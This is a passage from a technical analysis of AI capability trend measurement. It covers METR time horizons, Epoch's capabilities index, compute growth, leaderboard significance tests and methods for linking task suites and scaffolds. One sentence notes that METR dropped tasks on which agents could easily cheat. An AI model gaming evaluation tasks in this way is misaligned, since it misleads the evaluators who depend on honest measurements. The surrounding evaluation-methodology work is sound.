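where *s* is the error that all models share and $e_i$ is the error specific to one model. The least-squares slope is

$$\hat k = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)\,\log_2 \hat h_i}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}$$

The terms $t_i - \bar t$ add up to zero, so *s* cancels out of the slope and only moves the whole line up or down.

Suppose 11 models appear at half-year intervals while the horizon doubles twice a year, and the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings and the separate errors 0.3. A single horizon then has a standard error of 0.85 doublings, a factor of 1.8, but the growth rate has a standard error of only 3%. If all of the error were separate, the growth rate's standard error would be 8%.

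In practice the sharing is only partial. After allowing for task length, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models' performance on the same tasks. The horizon estimates of models far apart in ability also depend on different tasks. A few five-minute tasks can determine the horizon of a 2023 model but tell us almost nothing about a 2026 model, and luck on long tasks mostly affects newer models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the records of 2025 fell between one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. An error in that range does change the slope of the trend line. When METR changed its task suite for version 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

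The bootstrap over tasks and runs also keeps the set of models fixed. Kwa and colleagues separately examined the effects of redrawing the models, errors in the human times and choices in the curve fitting, and found that tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty in their forecast. When fitting a regression to record results, it makes sense to pick the record-setters again in each redraw, because a different sample of tasks could have produced different records.

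### Records on Epoch's index

Because the Epoch Capabilities Index uses each model's best score on each benchmark, the list of records depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI pools results from different reasoning-effort settings and hosting companies, but only for models with the same name and release date, so GPT-4o versions from different months count as separate models. A model's index value may not describe any single setting, since its best score on one benchmark can come from high effort and its best on another from low effort.

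GPT-5 Pro has its own name and date, so it counts as a new model and a new record, at 150.3 points against 150.0 for GPT-5. Likewise, o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point. Epoch's frontier line since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year. It is a linear fit through 13 record-setting models, including GPT-5 Pro and o3-pro.

Epoch AI publishes values for all the models, including those that set no record, so readers can try other rules on the same data. Between 13 August 2025 and 13 August 2026, the record rose by 12.5 points and the average of the three best models to date rose by 13.7. The average for all models released from 1 May to 13 August rose by 11.5, from 142.3 in 2025 to 153.8 in 2026. The choice of rule changes the pace only modestly here, although the average release is 8 or 9 points below the record.

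The choice of dates matters about as much. GPT-5 set a record on 7 August 2025, so a comparison that starts on the 13th begins just after a jump. Moving both dates a week earlier gives a rise of 15.0 points. Fitting a line through many records, as Epoch does, relies less on any two dates.

In the same data, Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and none of the next 20 models, up to 13 August, beat it. By then, Epoch's trend line had reached 164.5. This isn't strong evidence of a slowdown, because the record was still within the 90% prediction interval and an earlier gap between records, from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, lasted over three months.

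### How the rule changes growth in training compute

Researchers who track training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, faced the same choice earlier. The documentation for Epoch AI's model database defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* uses the top five language models for its current headline figure, updated on 5 November 2026. Their training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval, fourfold to sixfold).

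The top-10 rule replaced an older one. In May 2024, Epoch AI compared several rules on data that began in 2010:

| Models included | Growth per year |
|---|---:|
| Top 10 at release | 5.3× |
| Older frontier rule | 3.7× |
| All notable models | 4.1× |

Notable models meet at least one of Epoch's criteria, such as many citations, a benchmark record or wide use. The older rule counted a model as frontier if its compute, on a logarithmic scale, was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for a two-year window. Every model in the window affects that threshold, and Epoch switched to the top-10 rule partly because it is less sensitive to models with low compute. Over five years, growth of 5.3× a year multiplies compute by about 4,200 and growth of 3.7× by about 690, so the results of the two rules differ by a factor of about six.

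The growth rate varied little with the size of the top group, staying between 5.15× and 5.44× for every size from 5 to 20. A separate Epoch analysis of data since 2018 found growth of about 4.2× a year, with no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15. Analysts working with similar data therefore don't need to worry much about the exact group size.

Outliers had more influence. DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowered the estimated growth after a slowdown around 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year. Their high compute was real, but it had a similar effect to a lucky measurement, because an extreme early point makes later growth look slower.

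Defining the frontier too narrowly also makes growth hard to estimate precisely. Epoch found growth of 10.9× a year for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, but there were only five of them, so the 90% interval ran from 4× to 63×.

### When the leaders are tied

Compute estimates at least differ by large factors. The scores of leading agents are often so close that a new record means very little.

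*Coding Agents Have Converged* examined this on SWE-bench Verified in July 2026. The ten best systems all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the remaining 164 can separate any of them. The top two systems each solved 396 tasks, including 378 that both solved. Only 36 tasks separate these two, with each system solving 18 that the other failed.

This effective number of tasks depends on which systems are compared. Across all 134 submissions, 94% of the tasks separate at least some systems.

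To compare two systems, *Coding Agents Have Converged* uses an exact McNemar test, which looks only at the tasks where their results differ. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the first system solved and *c* the number that only the second solved. If neither system has an advantage, each of these tasks is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. The test works out how often fair coins would produce a split at least as uneven:

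$$p = 2\,\Pr\big(X \le \min(b, c)\big), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}\left(b + c, \tfrac12\right)$$

When *b* and *c* are equal, as they are for the top two, the formula gives a value above 1, so *p* is capped at 1. By convention, a difference is significant if *p* is below 0.05.

Among the top thirty entries, the median pair of neighbours has 61 tasks that only one of the two systems solved, split 31 to 30. To be significant, the split would have to be at least 39 to 22, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points. If the two scores were treated as independent samples instead of being paired by task, the lead would have to be about 5 points. None of the 29 pairs of neighbours differs significantly, and neither does any pair up to five ranks apart. The top eight systems are all within 14 tasks of each other. A new system that solved 400 tasks would beat the record by four, which could easily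 be chance.

Of the 435 possible pairs among the thirty systems, 194 still differ significantly, or 41 after correcting for the number of comparisons. The data include only one run per submission, and the test doesn't account for how much a system's results would vary between runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Keeping only the 209 tasks that separate at least some of the top twenty widens the spread of the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 points. This makes the leaderboard look more informative, but still no neighbours differ significantly, because the removed tasks already had no effect on the paired test. Leaving aside exact ties, it would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind to show a significant difference between a typical pair of leading neighbours. Tasks that the leaders disagree on, and that mostly favour one of them, would help far more. A larger benchmark works well when the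 systems are further apart. On SWE-bench's full test set of 2,294 tasks, 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs differ significantly, with a median gap of 42 tasks.

Similar limits apply to the other trends. On Epoch's index, the top four models in August 2026 were within 1.5 points of each other, but each had a 90% interval about 6 points wide. METR has too few hard tasks, and when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

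One sensible way to draw the trend line is to replace the record with the average score of all the systems that don't differ significantly from the leader. On SWE-bench Verified, that would be one point based on eight systems. Another is to rerun an apparent record-holder and the system it beat before adding the record to the line.

### Missing models

All five rules assume that the data include the frontier models. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. In May 2026, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than every model released before it, so METR's data may well have been missing a record result.

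How much a missing model changes the slopes depends on which model it is. If nobody tests G in the constructed series, H sets a record with 38 points, and the slope falls from 15.0 to 10.2 for the record regression and from 11.4 to 8.8 for all releases. If F is missing instead, the record regression doesn't change, but the slope for all releases rises from 11.4 to 13.5.

An evaluator who tests mainly the models expected to lead can draw a good frontier if those expectations are right. The main risk is missing a surprisingly strong model from a less prominent developer. An average of the same results is harder to interpret, because it covers only the models that someone thought worth testing. Eleven of the 14 models in METR's version 1.1 set records, so its results can't be used to estimate an average for all releases. Epoch covers many more models, but it also focuses particularly on those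 that might be at the frontier.

The most recent part of the line is the most likely to change because some new models are missing only temporarily. To enter Epoch's index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for guessing and known errors. A new model may not have four such scores yet, and a very strong one may score above 90% on many of the older benchmarks.

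METR sometimes evaluates a model before release, but it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public. The trend therefore describes public models, and developers may be using better ones internally. A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it shifts the trend line to the right without changing its slope. If the delay grows by one month each year, the public trend will be about 8% slower than the internal one. The dates of first internal use would be more relevant for assessing risks inside an AI company, but outsiders rarely have them.

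### When an average is better

The frontier is the natural measure of what the best systems can do. An average is better for studying the models most people use, or how quickly the rest of the field follows the leaders. It is also safer when each model has only one noisy score, because errors in both directions largely cancel out over many models. An average is safer, too, for comparing periods with very different numbers of releases, since the best score among 30 similar models probably reflects more luck than the best score among 5.

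How well an average tracks progress depends on the rule for including models. If developers start releasing more small, cheap models, the average can fall even though every type of model is improving. Averaging one flagship model per developer, or only models in a fixed price range, removes most of this problem.

The average can also rise faster than the frontier when a group starts far behind. Epoch's 2024 analysis found that the training compute of notable language models had grown by 9.5× a year since mid-2017, nearly twice as fast as that of the top 10 models of all kinds. Language models started small and caught up with the largest systems around 2020. After that, the top language models' compute grew by about 5× a year, so a forecast based on the earlier average would have been much too high.

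## Joining measurements when scaffolds, tasks or software are replaced

A trend line that covers several years usually includes scores from several versions of the test. Evaluators move to new evaluation software, drop a scaffold that no longer works, or add harder tasks once models solve most of the old ones. Each replacement leaves two series of scores on different scales. If an analyst plots the new scores after the old ones, any jump the replacement caused will look like progress or decline.

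Linking puts the two series on one scale by means of something they share, usually a few models measured in both.

### How to link two series

1. Choose linking models that cover the whole range of release dates and abilities on the trend line. A model that fails or solves nearly everything in either series is of little use.
2. Run these models in both versions. If tasks and software change together, run at least some of them in all four combinations.
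3. Calculate each model's shift on a scale where the same shift could apply to every model. For time horizons this is a logarithm, so the shift of model *i* in doublings is

$$d_i = \log_2 h_i^{\text{new}} - \log_2 h_i^{\text{old}}$$

For pass rates, use the difference in logits.

4. Average the shifts. With *n* linking models whose shifts have standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the average is *s*/√*n*.
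5. Test whether the shift is the same for all the models. Compare its spread with the noise from repeating runs in one version, and check whether it rises or falls with release date.
6. If it passes, add the average shift to all the old results and include its standard error in every comparison across the join.

Errors in linking one series to the next affect comparisons of levels more than estimates of the slope. The squares of successive link errors add, so three links with standard errors of 0.17 doublings each leave a standard error of about 0.3 doublings between the first series and the fourth. If the models are evenly spaced and the join is in the middle of a series *T* years long, a link error of *e* doublings changes the slope by about 1.5*e*/*T* doublings a year. For an error of 0.17 doublings and a three-year series, that is 0.085 doublings a year, or about 3% of a trend of three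 doublings a year.

A shift that varies with release date is more serious because a longer series doesn't reduce its effect on the slope. Suppose the old version gives a slope of *k* doublings a year, and the new version adds γ doublings for each year later that a model was released. The new version's slope is then *k* + γ.

### Five models on Vivaria and Inspect

When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on both platforms with the same set of tasks. METR gives these horizons in minutes:

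| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Ratio | Shift (doublings) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 | −0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 | +0.08 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 | −0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 | +0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 | −0.10 |

The average shift is −0.10 doublings, or a ratio of 0.94. Its standard error is 0.17 doublings, and with only five models the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.67 to 1.31. The move made no detectable difference on average, but it could have changed horizons by up to about a third in either direction.

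The average ratio also fits some models poorly. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o before METR moved to Inspect, and METR had converted the model's old result with the average ratio, its estimated horizon would have been 8.6 minutes. The horizon measured with Inspect was 6.0 minutes.

How strongly the spread in the five shifts suggests real differences between models depends on how much a measured horizon varies when an evaluator repeats everything on the same platform. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings, five models with equal true shifts would show at least this much spread about 11% of the time. If it is 0.15 doublings, they would do so only 1% of the time. Linking studies would therefore benefit from repeating the measurements for a few models on one platform.

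METR also ran a more sensitive test, comparing each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold for some reason suited them slightly better. Changing the software had therefore also changed the scaffold. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference, and METR found nothing systematic in the outliers.

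The shifts tend to be higher for newer models. A line fitted to them against release date rises by 0.48 doublings a year, so the five horizons double every 122 days on Vivaria and every 105 days on Inspect. The slope is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.3 doublings a year. It also halves when GPT-4o is excluded, so both correcting for it and ignoring it are risky.

The published intervals for single horizons are wide enough to obscure these differences between platforms. For Opus 4.5 on Vivaria, the interval runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes. That width mostly reflects which tasks happen to be in the test. Both platforms used the same tasks, so much of the error cancels when we compare them, and the overlap between their intervals is weak evidence that the move was harmless.

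METR also ran three of the models on its new task suite on both platforms, which completes the four combinations (again in minutes):

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowers the time horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raises it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raises it by 23% on Vivaria and 53% on Inspect. How much of o3's overall rise from 94 to 119 minutes came from the tasks therefore depends on which change is counted first. The new tasks add 22 of the 25 minutes if they are counted first, but 41 minutes if the software is counted first, because the move to Inspect has by then lowered the horizon by 16 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely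 changes, so an evaluator who had used it as the only linking model would have concluded that the old and new setups matched.

GPT-4o's large shift may be partly due to the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian use 228 METR tasks and 26 models to fit a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to the straight line that METR's method assumes over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 20-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than 5-minute ones. A small change in ability therefore moves the horizon a long way in this range. GPT-4o's fall from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes represents a much smaller loss of ability than the same percentage fall would for a model at five hours. Linking measurements on the ability scale would avoid exaggerating shifts in this range.

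### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

The new tasks belong to Time Horizon 1.1, which replaced the original version in early 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, increasing the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It fixed or dropped tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat on them. The other 102 original tasks carried over unchanged. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

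METR's published comparison includes seven of the 14 re-estimated models, listed here by release date with horizons in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
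| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Between the two versions, estimates for the GPT-4 models fell by almost half on average and those for the 2025 models rose by 23%, which steepens the trend by roughly 0.6 doublings a year. An analyst who checked only the geometric mean ratio would miss this change, because the ratio is 0.96.

The published trend changed by about the same amount. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the number of doublings a year from 2.2 to 2.8 and annual growth in the horizon from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The old and new trends use slightly different sets of models, but the shifts in the table are large enough to account for most of the change.

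METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to noise between runs, and slightly to the software. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Refitting both versions on the 102 unchanged tasks would help show how much of the tilt comes from the new and edited tasks.

The new doubling time falls inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this offers limited reassurance. METR points out that the interval describes what could happen with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share many of theirs. Replacing only some of the tasks should have moved the result less than replacing all of them would.

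The larger suite improved precision. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate in version 1.0 and 2.3 times in version 1.1.

METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so for the trend since 2019 it joined their old horizons to the new ones without adjustment. The doubling time of this stitched trend is 196.5 days, compared with 195.8 before. The two figures are close because the lower GPT-4 results slow the early part of the trend, the higher recent results speed up the later part, and these changes happen to offset each other. The close agreement therefore does not mean that the two versions are interchangeable. The points also fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

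The unadjusted join assumes that the three oldest models would have the same horizons on the new suite, even though the horizons of both GPT-4 models fell by a third or more. Halving the three oldest horizons would give a long-run doubling time of roughly 180 days, which is still within METR's interval of 162 to 223 days. The long-run trend is therefore much less sensitive to the join than the recent trend.

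Two of the version 1.1 estimates, for an early GPT-4 and for o1-preview, come from runs of the new tasks that METR completed on Vivaria before those models were retired, so even the new series mixes results from different platforms.

### When only the analysis changes

A change in the analysis needs no linking models if the evaluator has kept the raw results, because all of them can be recalculated. METR made such a correction in March 2026. Its old calculation included a penalty on steep success curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow, and so lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The fix cut some recent estimates by up to 20% and had less effect on early models, so it flattened the trend. The version 1.1 doubling times given above predate the fix, and anyone extending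 that series should use the recalculated horizons throughout.

Models near the top of the task range make poor linking models because their horizons depend heavily on how the success curve is fitted and which tasks are included. METR tried about a dozen ways of fitting the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, the horizon estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up 15% of the suite, lowered its horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because this removed a few research engineering tasks on which it had done very well. The same change moved most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%.

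### Adding much longer tasks

By mid-2026 METR needed a harder task suite because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. According to Newsroom America, METR's update of 20 November 2026 adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than the originals, as well as more open-ended tasks.

Running the same models on both suites can't easily link a suite of very long tasks to one that starts with tasks of a few seconds. Suppose success falls by 0.6 logits each time task length doubles. A model with a 4-minute horizon then has a 0.5% chance of completing a 32-hour task, and a model with a 32-hour horizon has a 99.5% chance of completing a 4-minute one. Testing either model on tasks suited to the other would therefore provide almost no information for linking the suites. The link has to go through models of intermediate ability, each overlapping the next.

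Time horizons can also be linked through human time. In principle, an analyst can plot horizons from two suites together even if the suites share no models or tasks, because both are measured in minutes of human work. This works only if an hour of human work is comparable across the suites. Time Horizon 1.1 shows that it may not be, since the same model can have quite different horizons on two suites from the same organisation. Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix of the November update to estimating difficulty and timing people on the tasks.

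Estimated times are a particular risk for long tasks. From tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are also the most likely to be overestimated, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. If the times for all the long tasks were double their true values, horizons in that range would double too, while the horizons of older models would stay the same. If horizons double every four months, this error would look like four extra months of progress.

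ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculates METR's results with the uncertainty in human times included. The intervals for individual horizons widen by 14%, while the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. These results suggest that errors in human times mostly shift the whole trend line. But ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that would change its slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and the trend is too flat.

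The open-ended tasks raise a different difficulty. No model succeeded at the task of designing new evaluations, for instance. A task that every model fails gives no information about how the old and new scales line up, though it may become useful once some models succeed.

### Linking through shared benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index links dozens of benchmarks through the models they have in common, without relying on how long tasks take humans. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The original version combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score.

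The index uses the equation given earlier, in which a model's expected score depends on its capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and its slope α. Turning the equation round shows how it converts a score *p* into a capability:

$$C = D + \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{\alpha}$$

Epoch AI currently gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model that scores 39% on WeirdML has a capability of about 140, and one that scores 72% on ARC-AGI has a capability of about 150. We can therefore put the second model about 10 points ahead of the first, even if they have never taken the same test. This is possible because other models have scores on both benchmarks, and those scores determine the difficulties and slopes.

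The calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The current index uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each estimated quantity.

The scale's zero point and unit have to be chosen, because the scores alone do not determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving every slope. The original paper set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models therefore have no error margins, and every other model's margin describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

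Analysts can link the index to time horizons in the same way. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to models with both measurements:

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Here the horizon is in minutes and *C* is on the paper's original scale. The formula predicts 85% of the variation in log horizons. It gives about 3.8 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's 3.5 and 214 in version 1.1. The frontier in the paper rose by 0.55 units a year, which translates into a horizon doubling time of about four months. That is close to METR's result for recent models, but the formula was fitted to METR's horizons, so the agreement is partly a result of the fit and is not independent confirmation.

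### Scores from different scaffolds

The equation has no term for the scaffold, so it works best when all the scores on a benchmark come from the same setup. Epoch AI's own evaluations use a consistent setup, but Ho and colleagues note that the scores they collected from elsewhere generally don't come from the same scaffold for every model. Epoch AI lists this dependence on the evaluation setup as one of the method's limitations.

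A better scaffold raises a model's estimated capability more when it improves more of the model's scores. Suppose a model has scores on four benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1, and a better scaffold raises one score from 50% to 60%. The capability estimate from that benchmark rises by 4 points, but the average across all four rises by about 1 point, which is less than a month of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. If the scaffold raises all four scores in the same way, the average rises by the full 4 points, or about three and a half months of progress. Combining benchmarks therefore reduces the effect of isolated differences between scaffolds, but not the effect of a general improvement in them.

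An analyst can handle a known scaffold change by treating the benchmark in its new scaffold as a separate benchmark, with its own difficulty and slope. Models run in both scaffolds then link the two, much as they did for Vivaria and Inspect. However, as Ho and colleagues point out, splitting a benchmark in two almost doubles its influence on the index, because the method uses total scores instead of individual questions. Giving each half a lower weight would correct this.

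### Why an old score can move

METR fits each model's success curve separately, so adding a new model doesn't change earlier models' time horizons. Epoch AI's index fits all its data together, so new data can change old values, though only slightly, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

A new result for one of the two reference models is the easiest case to follow. Suppose the fit gives raw capabilities of 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for a newer model (the figures are invented). The newer model's index value is

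$$130 + 20 \times \frac{2.8 - 1.0}{2.0 - 1.0} = 166$$

Now suppose someone runs GPT-5 on another benchmark, and a good result raises its raw capability to 2.05. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, so the newer model drops to 164.3. A model halfway between the two reference models would move by only half a point. Revisions of this kind therefore affect frontier models most, and the frontier will move further from the reference models each year until Epoch chooses new ones.

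New benchmarks cause revisions too. Most models score near zero on a new and difficult benchmark, where the curve is flat and scores provide little information about difficulty. Ho and colleagues think that their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. It may therefore overrate a model that has an early success on one. As later models score in the middle of the curve, the estimated difficulty will fall, and that model's lead will shrink.

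Any quoted score needs the date of the fit that produced it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure how far Astra advanced the record, an analyst should take the earlier models' scores from the same fit, not from a table saved in August.

The choice of benchmarks can also change how models rank. Lee gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics, but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. A single scale assumes that a model that is ahead on one benchmark will tend to be ahead on the others. Astra and Fable have different strengths, so replacing some mathematics benchmarks with coding ones would move Fable up and Astra down even if neither model changed.

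### What sparse links do

Ho and colleagues identify overlap in the models tested as the main practical constraint on the method. They could not compare 20 of their 38 benchmarks with METR's horizons because each shared fewer than five models with METR's data. A small overlap can also make a relationship look stronger than it is. Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, predicted 97% of the variation in log horizons, more than the full index did, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

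Anthropic used an internal version of the index to assess Claude Mythos Preview. According to a profile of Epoch AI, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two groups, so its values cannot be compared directly with Epoch's public ones.

A calculation shows how much the number and spread of the links matter. Suppose an analyst converts internal values to the public scale with a straight line, and each linking model has an error of 2 points. These are the standard errors of the converted values:

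| Linking models | At 145 | At 165 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three, at 140, 145 and 150 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Twelve, evenly spaced from 120 to 164 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Because the three models used for the conversion have similar scores, it is precise near those scores but imprecise at the frontier, where the standard error of 5.8 points equals about five months of progress. Adding one model near 165 would help more than adding several near 145.

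Which models link the measurements also matters. If only Claude models, which tend to be stronger at coding than at vision, have scores on both sides, linking through them assumes that this profile is typical. Internal coding benchmarks would then seem easier than they are for models in general, and a competitor's model would get too little credit for a good score on them. Anthropic can still use the internal index to compare successive Claude models, since those comparisons don't depend on the link.

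## Separating model effects from scaffold effects in a table of runs

We can lay out a leaderboard as a table with a row for each model and a column for each scaffold. Most cells will be empty, but the filled ones give some information about how much models and scaffolds each matter. Estimates from such tables differ widely. Bulut attributes 81% of the differences in ability to models in the part of SWE-bench Verified where models and scaffolds cross. In a small experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a similar split puts the scaffolds' share at about 88%. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds are in the table.

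### A regression for leaderboards

Bulut's method is a mixed regression, which treats the effects of models and scaffolds as random draws and estimates how widely they vary. For run *a*, which puts model *m* in scaffold *s*, the chance of solving task *j* is

$$\text{logit}(p_{aj}) = \mu_m + \gamma_s + \delta_a - b_j$$

Here *μ* is the model effect, *γ* the scaffold effect, *δ* the pair effect and *b* the difficulty of the task. The regression assumes that each kind of effect follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and it estimates three variances:

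- $\sigma^2_\mu$ measures how much models differ after allowing for their scaffolds.
- $\sigma^2_\gamma$ measures how much scaffolds differ after allowing for their models.
- $\sigma^2_\delta$ measures how far runs depart from the sum of the other two effects.

A share is one of these variances divided by the total of all three. For example, variances of 5.11, 0.85 and 0.31 give shares of 81%, 14% and 5%. The total excludes the variance in task difficulty.

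If a system shares neither its model nor its scaffold with any other system in the table, its results determine only the sum of its model, scaffold and pair effects. The regression divides that sum in proportion to the variances of the three effects. With Bulut's variance estimates from all 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified (1.66 for models, 1.19 for scaffolds and 0.29 for pairs), a system 2 logits above average gets about 1.06 for its model, 0.76 for its scaffold and 0.18 for the pair, even if all of its advantage came from the scaffold.

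On this leaderboard, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds have only one model. A model that ran only in a widely shared scaffold, such as *mini-swe-agent*, can still be compared with the other models in it, but its own effect remains mixed with its pair effect. For most runs, the split between model and scaffold effects depends more on the regression's assumptions than on the data.

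### Finding the runs that cross

Bulut therefore repeats the analysis on what he calls the connected core:

1. Remove every run whose model appears in only one scaffold.
2. Remove every run whose scaffold appears with only one model.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

The repetition matters because each removal can expose another run. Suppose models A and B have both run in scaffolds P and Q, and model C has run in Q and R. Scaffold R has only one model, so C's run in R goes. That leaves C with a single scaffold, so its run in Q goes too. The core is A and B in P and Q. (It is also worth checking that the core forms one piece. Two separate blocks of runs could both survive the procedure without sharing a model or scaffold.)

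On SWE-bench Verified, the core has only 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds. Models and scaffolds are much better crossed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, partly because many models have run in its reference scaffold. Its core has 98 of the 143 runs, with 26 models and 18 scaffolds.

| Runs analysed | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 with one disclosed model | 68% | 24% | 7% |
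| SWE-bench Verified, core of 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, core of 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The SWE-bench core is too small to estimate the shares precisely. Its 95% intervals are 54% to 93% for models, 2% to 39% for scaffolds and 2% to 14% for pairs, so the full table's scaffold share of 38% is just inside the core's interval. The intervals for all runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are much narrower, at 82% to 93% for models, 4% to 14% for scaffolds and 2% to 6% for pairs.

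Using the core does more than remove confounding. The scaffold variance falls from 1.19 to 0.85, but the model variance also triples from 1.66 to 5.11, because the core happens to contain systems that differ far more in ability. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold share in the core would have been 30%, not 14%. A scaffold variance of 0.85 is not small, since its standard deviation of 0.92 logits is enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 72%.

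### Are the effects additive?

If pair effects were zero, an analyst could add a model effect to a scaffold effect and get the ability of any system. Bulut tests this by fitting the regression with and without the pair term and comparing the fits. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, and values above 3.84 are conventionally significant. Dropping a term from the full regression gives these values in the two cores:

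| Term dropped | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pair | 184.9 | 181.2 |
| Model | 24.7 | 145.4 |
| Scaffold | 2.6 | 15.3 |

The pair term has the smallest share of the variance but the largest test statistic. This is because hundreds of tasks measure each run precisely, which makes a departure of half a logit from the additive prediction easy to detect. The scaffold variance on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, is estimated from only ten scaffolds. Its p-value is .11, or about .055 after the usual correction for a variance that can't be negative.

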